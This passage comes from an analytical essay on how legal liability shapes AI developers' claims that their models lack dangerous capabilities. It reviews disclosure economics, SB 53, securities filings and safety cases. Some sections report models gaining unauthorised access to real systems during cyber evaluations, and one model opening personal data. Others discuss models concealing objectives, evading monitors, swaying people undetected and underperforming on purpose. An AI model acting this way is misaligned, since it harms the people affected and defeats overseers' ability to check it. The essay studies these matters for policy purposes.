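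Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2019), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, contradict the example more directly. They describe a seller who advises buyers about a product and chooses how much to exaggerate and how vague to be. Buyers can see the vagueness but not the exaggeration. An authority then samples customers and compares what the seller told them with what they received. If the average exaggeration is statistically significant, the authority imposes a fine equal to its estimate of the exaggeration.

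Vague advice produces scattered reports from customers, which makes exaggeration harder to prove. But when scattered evidence does lead to a conviction, the estimate of the exaggeration, and therefore the fine, tends to be larger. The seller balances these effects by being moderately vague, and it needs to be vaguer when it exaggerates more.

Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that higher fines reduce both exaggeration and vagueness, because vagueness serves to hide exaggeration. Advice becomes more exaggerated and vaguer when the authority needs stronger evidence to convict. If the authority questions four times as many customers, exaggeration falls by half but vagueness stays the same.

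In the simple example, by contrast, higher penalties make developers vaguer. Those developers believe their claims and hedge only in case they are wrong. They have no exaggeration to give up, so a higher penalty just gives them more reason to hedge. Which account fits better depends on whether a developer uses vague words to hide what it knows or to protect itself in case it is wrong.

The authority in Drugov and Troya-Martinez's theory also has better evidence than an AI regulator is likely to have. It can question many customers about the same seller soon after the sale. A regulator checking an absence claim has only one model and one claim to examine, and may wait years for proof that the claim was false. It might therefore struggle to impose the fines that reduce vagueness in the theory.

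Research is also divided on whether liability discourages sellers from withholding bad news. According to Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's *Damages and Materiality*, Dye showed in 2017 that higher damages for withholding bad news can make sellers withhold more of it. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about what a silent seller may be hiding, so they pay more, which makes silence more profitable. Schantl and Wagenhofer found that this result can disappear if managers also lose reputation when their silence is discovered.

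In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, a firm receives news at random times between compulsory reports. When damages are low, the firm publishes only news above a certain level. As damages rise, it may switch to publishing everything, and it switches sooner if the law sets a higher bar for what counts as material.

Dye's result depends on buyers collecting the damages, so it is relevant to securities law, where investors can recover their losses, but not to SB 53, whose penalties compensate nobody. An investor who could sue over an unreported capability might worry less about a hedged claim, which would make hedging more attractive to the developer.

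### How liability affects testing

Liability can also change how much a developer tests. Suppose the developer has not yet tested its model, which has a 30 per cent chance of having the capability, as in the earlier example. The developer can run no test, the careless test or the careful test. If it finds the capability, it says so and earns nothing. Otherwise it makes a flat denial. The table shows its average earnings per model, before subtracting the cost of any test.

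| Rule | No test | Careless test | Careful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of any size, but only if the developer knew that the denial was false | 10 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Penalty of 20 for any false denial that someone discovers | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Penalty of 100 for any false denial that someone discovers | −5.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected penalty of 4 for a denial without a careful test, true or false | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |

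When liability depends on knowledge, a developer is best off not testing, because it cannot know about a capability it never looked for. A larger penalty does not change this. Rule 10b-5 has this weakness, although it also covers recklessness, which might include avoiding a test for fear of the result. SB 53's exception has the weakness to a lesser extent, because a developer must show more than sincerity if reasonable developers would have tested.

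A penalty for false denials can encourage testing only if it is large enough. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, a false denial costs the developer 10 on average, which is exactly what the denial earns. The developer then gains nothing by testing, so it will guess if testing costs anything. Corts's 2009 draft proves more generally that no firm pays for a test if the expected penalty only takes away the profit from a false claim.

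The draft also shows why a rule against unsupported claims works differently. A firm prefers testing to guessing if

c ≤ (1 − γ)(F − G) + S

where c is the cost of the test, γ is the firm's own estimate of the probability that its claim is true, F is the expected penalty for a false claim, G is the extra profit from a claim that buyers believe, and S is the expected penalty for a claim without a test behind it. Suppose that F is 100, G is 10 and S is zero. A firm that is 90 per cent sure of its claim would pay up to 9 for a test, but one that is 99 per cent sure would pay only 0.9. The confident firm expects to be right, so the penalty for being wrong hardly worries it. It cannot discount S in the same way, because it knows that it has not tested. If S is 4, the confident firm would pay up to 4.9.

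Substantiation therefore has the most effect on developers that are sure their models are harmless. A large penalty for false claims may not influence these developers. Substantiation also affects testing differently from a duty to disclose. Matthews and Postlewaite found that a seller that must publish every test result may avoid testing, whereas a substantiation rule requires the seller to test before making the claim.

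Canadian companies have argued that the substantiation rule is unnecessary because the law already bans false claims, so the only additional claims it prohibits are true ones that nobody tested. According to Corts's draft, Canada's Competition Tribunal refused to apply the rule in a 2006 case because the government had offered almost no evidence to justify this limit on free speech. The Tribunal upheld the rule in a 2008 case in which Corts testified for the government. The draft also describes the American position as ambivalent. The FTC reserves the right to consider tests that a company ran after making a claim, and sometimes gives the benefit of the doubt to a claim that proves true.

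Corts assumes that a firm can buy a test that reveals the truth with certainty. No such test exists for the absence of a capability, so a regulator would have to decide how strong a test must be to count as support. If the regulator accepted the careless test in the table, the developer would earn 8.5 with that test and 7.3 with the careful one, so the rule would encourage weak testing.

Corts also leaves out the firm's choice of wording, though he points out that it matters. A company that is unsure whether its herbicide kills 80 per cent of weeds could claim 60 per cent, which attracts fewer buyers but is more likely to be true. An AI developer could similarly skip the test and publish a hedged claim. In the example, this option limits how far a penalty for false claims can encourage careful testing. The careful test misses a tenth of dangerous models, and a hedged claim brings the penalty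 a tenth as often as a flat denial, so each reduces the expected penalty by the same amount. With a penalty of 100, the developer earns 5.8 from careful testing and a flat denial, and 4.5 from an untested hedge. With a penalty of 200, it earns 4.3 and 3.0. The difference is 1.3 in both cases, so that is the most it would pay for the careful test at either penalty.

A fault standard removes this limit if courts apply it accurately. The careful developer then earns 7.3 whatever the penalty, while the value of the untested hedge falls as the penalty rises. The developer would therefore pay up to 2.8 for a careful test at a penalty of 100, and 4.3 at a penalty of 200. Sceptical readers could have a similar effect, since a hedged claim would be worth less than 6 if they suspected that the developer had run no tests.

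## Have developers' claims become more hedged, and is liability the cause?

If the threat of liability makes developers hedge, their wording should have changed as the threat grew. The table compares claims about leading models from May 2025 to September 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, midway through this period. The claims about Google's and Meta's models come from Samadi, who compared eight release documents. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quoted Anthropic's September 2026 remarks. Quotation marks show the developer's own words, and the other entries are paraphrases.

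| Date | Model | Claim | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training who try to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Refusal to deny |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated as High | Refusal to deny |
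| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Did not reach any of Google's Critical Capability Levels | Threshold claim |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", nor on AI self-improvement | Threshold claim |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), cybersecurity | "we cannot rule out the possibility" that it reaches High | Refusal to deny |
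| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), AI self-improvement | "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement" | Threshold claim |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards; remaining risk acceptable | Admission of a probable capability |
| August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity; later, "preliminary evidence" that it may reach it | Refusal to deny |
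| September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Reaches Critical in cybersecurity | Admission |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research | Flat denial |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's current models | On the same question, "the evidence is no longer certain" | Refusal to deny |

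Over ten months, OpenAI went from denying that its models had dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, to expressing doubt, to admitting that they did. But the table shows no general trend towards hedging. In the two oldest claims, developers declined to deny a capability, and in one of the newest, a developer flatly denied one. The table covers a few prominent statements by four companies, so it cannot show how common each kind of claim is.

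Claims can also become less confident without becoming vaguer. According to Samadi, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 relied on examples and narrative, while recent reports by Anthropic and Meta give explicit thresholds, scores and outside evaluations. The statement "We cannot rule out High" leaves open whether the model has reached that capability level, but it refers to a published definition and commits the developer to safeguards.

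### Timing

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI went from denying High capability in cybersecurity to declining to rule it out, which fits the liability explanation.

The other dates fit the liability explanation less well. Anthropic refused to deny uplift from Claude Opus 4 four months before California's governor signed SB 53. OpenAI published its November denial seven weeks after he signed it, when its lawyers should have known what the Act would ban. Samadi notes that as early as 2023, OpenAI described its safety measures for GPT-4 as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

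So SB 53 did not start the hedging. Liability under other laws could still have contributed, because consumer, securities and injury law already applied to AI companies in 2025.

In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI hedged on cybersecurity but gave a firm denial on AI self-improvement, repeating the November sentence word for word. If fear of lawsuits had made OpenAI cautious about all its claims, it would probably have softened both. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers some cyberattacks and does not list AI self-improvement. A lawyer might therefore have worried more about the cybersecurity claim, so the difference does not fully rule out liability as a cause of the hedging.

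### Rising capability

OpenAI also had new evidence about cybersecurity. In its November card, OpenAI reported how four of its models performed on the same four simulated network attacks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed none. GPT-5.1 completed one, GPT-5-Codex two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all four. OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and its Safety Advisory Group recommended harder cyber tests. Less than three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's early-warning thresholds. A reader of the November card could have predicted the change in wording without knowing about SB 53.

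The biology results also show how a firm denial becomes hard to support. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77 per cent, against 80 per cent for a consensus of experts, but it passed the experts if refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI explained in February that it counts refusals this way when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not hide ability. On another test, finding errors in laboratory protocols, every model in both cards scored below the median expert. OpenAI still treated both programming models as High in biology.

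Anthropic's statements of September 2026 are harder to explain by liability. In a single report, Anthropic flatly denied that its 2025 models could give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but declined to repeat the denial for its current models. The law was the same for both claims, but the models had changed. WDBO quotes Anthropic as describing its models as now "capable of assisting in a range of complex scientific research tasks".

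One of the older models was Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had refused to rule out uplift in 2025. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one concerned people with basic training and the later one sophisticated users. Anthropic also had more than a year of extra evidence about Opus 4 when it took the later position. But it may have thought a mistake about an old model was less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so even this comparison doesn't fully rule out liability as a cause.

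Anthropic also became more cautious about a different kind of claim. Its August 2026 Risk Report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". It chose the higher rating because of uncertainty that followed disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its earlier rating and also to fear lawsuits. Its stated motive doesn't show which mattered more, since a company would be unlikely to cite fear of lawsuits in a safety report.

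### The cost of a precautionary classification

A developer can add "our tests may not reveal everything the model can do" to a system card at no cost, but a precautionary classification obliges it to pay for safeguards, which may also delay the release or drive away customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could have avoided a false denial more cheaply by reporting only what their tests had found. They accepted the cost of safeguards instead, which suggests that they took the danger seriously, or at least wanted more than protection against being proved wrong.

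A simple calculation shows what an outsider can infer from the decision. Let q be the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability, H the loss to the developer if it has the capability and nobody has restricted it, e the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and k their cost. A developer that cares only about its own losses adopts safeguards when

q × e × H > k

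Suppose that H is 100, e is one half and k is 2. The developer then takes the precaution only if it puts the probability above 4 per cent, so a reader who knows these values can tell from the precaution whether the developer's private estimate is above that threshold. The reader can't infer anything about the estimate from a free disclaimer, because a developer would add one whether it put the probability at 0.1 or 40 per cent.

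The precaution becomes less informative as its cost falls. If the developer already runs the safeguards on other models and k drops to 0.5, it will take the precaution whenever q is above 1 per cent. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same biology safeguards as its other recent models, so treating it as High in biology probably cost little. Treating it as High in cybersecurity, a first for OpenAI, was a stronger signal, although OpenAI did not apply the safeguards for internal use that the dispute over the model was about.

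Developers can also partly control how burdensome a precaution is. In its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy's standard may have several reasonable interpretations and that it was hard to set a precise target for robustness. A developer that reads its own standard loosely can announce a precaution and do less to implement it. Failures in practice also weaken the signal. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off.

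Liability for harm may also encourage precautionary classification. If a company released a model without safeguards after tests had shown it might be dangerous, and someone used the model to cause harm, the company would find it hard to defend against a negligence claim. That gives developers a reason to install safeguards, while liability for false statements only gives them a reason to choose their words carefully. If lawyers did influence the classifications of Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the threat of liability may have made people safer.

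### Advice from lawyers

Lawyers have openly advised AI companies to choose words that are harder to test. In June 2026, Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, recommended "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They also advised checking statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They noted that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery.

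A company that followed this advice would have a reason to write "we take cyber risk seriously" instead of "the model does not reach High". But Pao and colleagues also told companies to record the factual basis for each claim before making it and to use technical terms consistently. Those steps would discourage unsupported denials without making supported ones vaguer.

Their article cites Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025. The growth rates it gives imply about 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023, so most of the increase came before SB 53 became law.

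Cooley is also one of two law firms working on OpenAI's stock market listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. That does not show OpenAI received this advice, and the partners said their opinions were not necessarily the firm's. OpenAI did not follow the advice when, a few months later, it placed Astra at a level defined in its own policy. The advice may have more effect outside safety reports. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds in their frameworks, but executives do not have to mention them in interviews.

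When California adopted SB 53, some commentators worried that its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would give companies a reason to avoid the subject, and that silence would be the safest choice in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject and that the Act would force them to discuss it in some detail in their reports. The Act could have both effects, making official reports longer and candid remarks elsewhere rarer. A table of published claims can't reveal the second effect, because it leaves out claims that developers decided not to make.

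### Anthropic's registration statement

The strongest sign of legal influence appears in a document written for investors. Anthropic published its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. A false denial would be especially risky there, because Section 11 can make the company liable even for an honest mistake. Anthropic's statements about capability in the risk section are mostly warnings:

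- Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.
- AI that helps with research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.
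- Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes this warning.
- Anthropic cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

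The last warning is close to an admission that any of Anthropic's claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability could be wrong. An investor who later sued over a missed capability would have to explain why the warning had not put them on notice. Discovering a dangerous capability could not prove any of the four warnings false.

Anthropic was more definite about danger, writing that people can misuse AI "to design biological weapons", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also gave details of past failures. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Because such access had already happened, warning only that it "may"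 occur could have misled investors in the same way as Matrixx's warning about lawsuits.

Anthropic did make one statement close to an absence claim, that it had found no evidence that the models in those incidents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. To prove this false, an investor would have to show that Anthropic had such evidence, not just that a model had evaded oversight unnoticed. The statement offers limited reassurance because Anthropic itself warned about models that conceal their behaviour.

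Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Mills counts about 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mills calls the filing unusually candid, but thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both judgements are reasonable, because a company can list many dangers without indicating how likely they are. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" would be just as true if the probability were one in a million.

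Ten weeks before the filing, Anthropic had rated one source of catastrophic risk "low". The warnings in the S-1 include no comparable rating. Stricter liability is one plausible explanation, but the documents also have different purposes, since a risk report estimates how likely a disaster is and a risk-factor section lists what could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

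OpenAI may eventually provide a second example. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for a public offering (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026.

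### What happened in other industries

Accounting researchers have studied how the threat of lawsuits affects what ordinary companies disclose. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared managers' earnings forecasts in the United States and Canada, where investors were much less likely to sue. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead. American managers were relatively more likely to issue forecasts when earnings were falling, but Canadian managers were not. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as company size and how much earnings varied.

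A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is good news for its developer. By analogy with earnings forecasts, a greater risk of lawsuits should lead developers to make fewer and vaguer claims of this kind. The analogy is imperfect because an earnings forecast is tested within months, while a claim about a model may go untested for years, which gives developers less reason to hedge.

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that investors had sued over their disclosures in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before. California's suit puts OpenAI in a somewhat similar position, though the plaintiff is a state and SB 53 limits how much OpenAI can leave out. But the trouble that leads to a lawsuit may also make managers less sure of the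 facts, and they might then say less even if nobody sued. Any study of OpenAI would have the same problem.

Research on risk warnings is more favourable to liability. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied risk factors in American companies' filings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the change because lower-risk companies improved their warnings. The safe harbour for predictions had already given higher-risk companies a reason to write good ones.

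*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found a less healthy incentive. Judges and SEC staff were less likely to find fault with a company's risk factors when the section was longer or the wording was standard. This is directly relevant to a filing with 93 pages of warnings. The finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that a company can protect itself by adding pages, but a cautious lawyer would probably add them.

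These studies suggest that companies make more of the disclosures that the law protects. American law protected meaningful warnings, and companies at risk of lawsuits wrote more of them. Earnings forecasts were voluntary, and companies that investors had sued became more guarded. If AI developers responded the same way, they would make fewer denials and give more warnings, which is roughly how Anthropic wrote its S-1. The studies are weaker evidence about system cards, which developers write under different rules and partly for technical readers. They also can't show how large the effect on AI developers would be.

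### How to separate liability from capability

To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to compare claims that rest on similar evidence but carry different legal risks. For example, they could compare claims about subjects that SB 53 covers, such as biological weapons, with claims about subjects it mostly does not, such as harmful manipulation, which Google includes in its safety framework.

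Suppose, with invented numbers, that firm denials fell from 80 to 40 per cent of claims about covered subjects after January 2026, and from 70 to 50 per cent of claims about other subjects. The 20-point fall for other subjects would estimate the effect of rising capability, and the additional 20-point fall for covered subjects might be the effect of the law. This works only if models approached the danger thresholds equally fast in both groups of subjects. Researchers could relax that assumption by comparing models whose test results put them equally close to a threshold, one released before the Act took effect and one after. Whoever classifies the wording of each claim should not know its date.

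They could also compare developers. Only large developers face fines under SB 53, so companies just below the revenue threshold would make a natural comparison group. But few companies train models large enough for the Act to apply, and the smaller ones tend to have weaker models. Researchers could also check whether OpenAI's wording changes after California's lawsuit while the wording of rivals with similar test results does not. But the rivals' lawyers will have read about the lawsuit too, and if they also become more cautious, the comparison will understate its effect.

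Drafts would be more revealing than any of these statistics. If a lawyer changed "does not reach High" to "we cannot rule out High" while the test results stayed the same, the edit would be direct evidence of legal influence. But lawyer-client confidentiality would probably keep such a draft from the public.

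## What would make claims of absence checkable?

A developer that worries about liability can replace its denials with warnings, but then readers learn less. It could instead make a claim that outsiders can check. "The model cannot take over a corporate network on its own" is a flat denial that gives them almost nothing to work with. Suppose that the developer published this instead (all the details are invented):

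> From 1 to 28 September 2026, we tested version 3.2 of the model, which is now on sale, using a copy we had trained not to refuse. The task was to gain administrator control of a simulated corporate network without human help. The model had a command line, standard attack tools and 50 million tokens per attempt. Four engineers had spent six weeks improving its prompts and training it on solved exercises. It made 30 attempts on each of ten networks and never succeeded, so we are 95 per cent confident that its average success rate under these conditions is below 1 per cent. We did not test larger token budgets, several copies working together, or help from a human. We will withdraw this claim within 14 days if anyone shows that version 3.2 can succeed, by any method, in at least 5 of 100 attempts on these networks. The claim expires on 31 March 2027.

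| Part of the claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the developer tested what it sells, and whether refusals could have hidden the ability |
| Task | Whether a later success is at the same task or an easier one |
| Elicitation | Whether an attacker could cheaply do more than the testers did |
| Attempts and upper bound | Whether the number of failures supports the stated confidence |
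| Conditions not tested | Which further tests would be most informative |
| Dates | Which tools existed at the time, and whether the claim is still current |
| Correction trigger | Whether the developer kept its promise when someone produced the evidence |

These details also let a reader see that the 1 per cent bound is an average over ten networks. An attacker would choose the easiest target, and 30 failures on any one network rule out only success rates above about 9.5 per cent. More attempts would be cheap, since all 300 would cost about $3,000 at the roughly $10 per run that the AI Security Institute reported for this token budget.

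The trigger requires five successes because one would prove little. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding five or more times. Because the trigger covers success "by any method", the developer must withdraw the claim even if someone succeeds under conditions the developer did not test, although the original statement would still be literally true.

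### Reporting standards

Developers could use an existing format for this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One criterion requires the developer to say which scores, if any, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In the paper's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert skill at solving laboratory problems. The test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, but a high score would be only weak evidence that the model has it.

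Other criteria cover what findings would overturn the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results. A developer that followed STREAM would therefore report a junior engineer's doubts if they were notable, even where *Omnicare* would let it omit them.

A report can meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to show whether a report gives readers enough information to find the test's flaws, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with human participants.

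Detailed reports might also help attackers. The number of attempts and the token budget would be of little use to them, but publishing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement about them in the report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations, so this may not add much work. But readers would have to trust the independent body, and its statement would be of little use unless the body specified what it had examined.

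### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

A developer can also publish the whole argument behind an absence claim as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). The argument has three steps:

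1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

If the first two steps are true, the third follows, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be harder. DeepMind supported the first step mainly by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supported the second step with five proxy tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

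Barrett and colleagues praised the paper's clear claim and thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly. They found the paper more open about its argument, and about some of the objections that could defeat it, than most public justifications for releasing a model.

The reviewers doubted the first step because people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but they put the CrowdStrike losses well above it. These incidents show that a single approved change can cause damage on this scale, but because both were accidents,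 they do not show how often oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur.

The proxy tests gave less evidence for the second step than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers found meaningful support in two of the stealth tests, one on covering up traces and one on evading an automated monitor. They thought two others gave weak evidence against the second step. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

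The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind's evidence therefore supported claims about how the model performed on the tests better than claims that it lacks the capability altogether.

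DeepMind also described the model as "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract but wrote the stronger "could not" in the diagram of the argument, where it left out the restriction to scheming. It did not define severe harm or say whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind could fix these faults by writing more precisely, without running another test.

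Other criticisms are harder to answer. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model, and no test described so far could rule it out. They also noted that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, DeepMind would need about three billion attempts without a failure. By that standard, no developer could support an absence claim with behavioural tests alone, and the reviewers accept this.

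The reviewers judged the argument as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, although they could not tell whether it had. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract a developer's bias towards its own case. Reviewers with that aim will find faults even in a good argument, so how serious the faults are matters more than how many there are.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months but did not name a measurable event that would invalidate it sooner. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, and by the time they published, DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro. A review this late can improve the next safety case but cannot inform the decision to release the model.

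### How hard should developers try?

The European Union's official answer is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. The Code is optional, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

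Developers that sign the Code promise to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to test it with the tools its users are expected to have. Their methods must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers must have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They also need engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

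The company in the earlier example tested its model for two weeks, half that time. If California sued it under SB 53, the attorney general could cite the Code as evidence of what reasonable testing involves, although the Code does not bind an American court.

The Code lets each developer decide which attackers are relevant, but its rules on protecting models from theft are more specific. They describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If developers had to match those resources when testing for cyberattack capabilities, readers could judge their effort against that standard. In the rewritten claim, four engineers spent six weeks on elicitation, or 24 person-weeks, while ten attackers working for three months would spend about 130.

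The public may see little of this effort, because developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Code, they do not have to publish even a summary if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reported practices with the Code's rules. A developer that tests thoroughly but reports little will look worse in such a comparison than it is.

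### Four legal and institutional designs

Lawmakers could encourage more checkable claims in several ways. The table shows how four of them would affect hidden effort, weak tests and vague terms.

| Design | Hidden effort | Weak tests | Vague terms | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for disclosed testing | Rewards developers for revealing it | Helps only if the law sets a minimum | Helps if the law requires definitions | People who lose the right to sue over a false claim |
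| Substantiation duty | Helps only if developers must publish their evidence | Penalises claims that go beyond the evidence | Forces developers to say what they have shown | Developers, especially small ones |
| Independent auditors | Lets auditors see it | Helps if auditors run their own tests | Helps if auditors reject undefined claims | Developers, and the few qualified testers |
| Tests registered in advance | Reveals tests that developers ran but did not report | Does not help by itself | Makes developers define success beforehand | Safety teams working to release deadlines |

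### A safe harbour for disclosed testing

A legislature could excuse developers from penalties for a false claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability if they had disclosed their testing in the detail shown above, knew of no contrary evidence and corrected the claim on time. Careful developers could then make claims that a large penalty would otherwise deter. Careless developers could also qualify, but they would have to disclose how little they had tested.

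The main danger is boilerplate. A safe harbour that rewarded disclaimers would probably produce more of it, because judges and regulators have been less likely to fault a company's risk warnings when they were long or used standard wording. The existing safe harbour for forward-looking statements depends partly on whether a warning is "meaningful", which is open to argument. The new one could instead require companies to disclose facts that change with each model, such as the number of attempts, the token budget and the hours spent on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues similarly tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether a report states that someone had independently checked the answer key.

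A safe harbour under SB 53 would not deprive victims of compensation, because the Act gives them none, but one under securities law would take away investors' right to damages. To limit the loss of rights, the law could protect developers only from liability for the statement itself, so that people injured by a negligently released model could still sue. The minimum standard of testing would also have to rise as methods improved, since a developer that met an old minimum would have no legal reason to do better.

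### A duty to hold evidence first

Lawmakers could extend the FTC's substantiation rule from advertising to every public claim that a catastrophic risk is absent, including claims in system cards. A developer would then have to define "meaningful uplift" before claiming that its model gave none.

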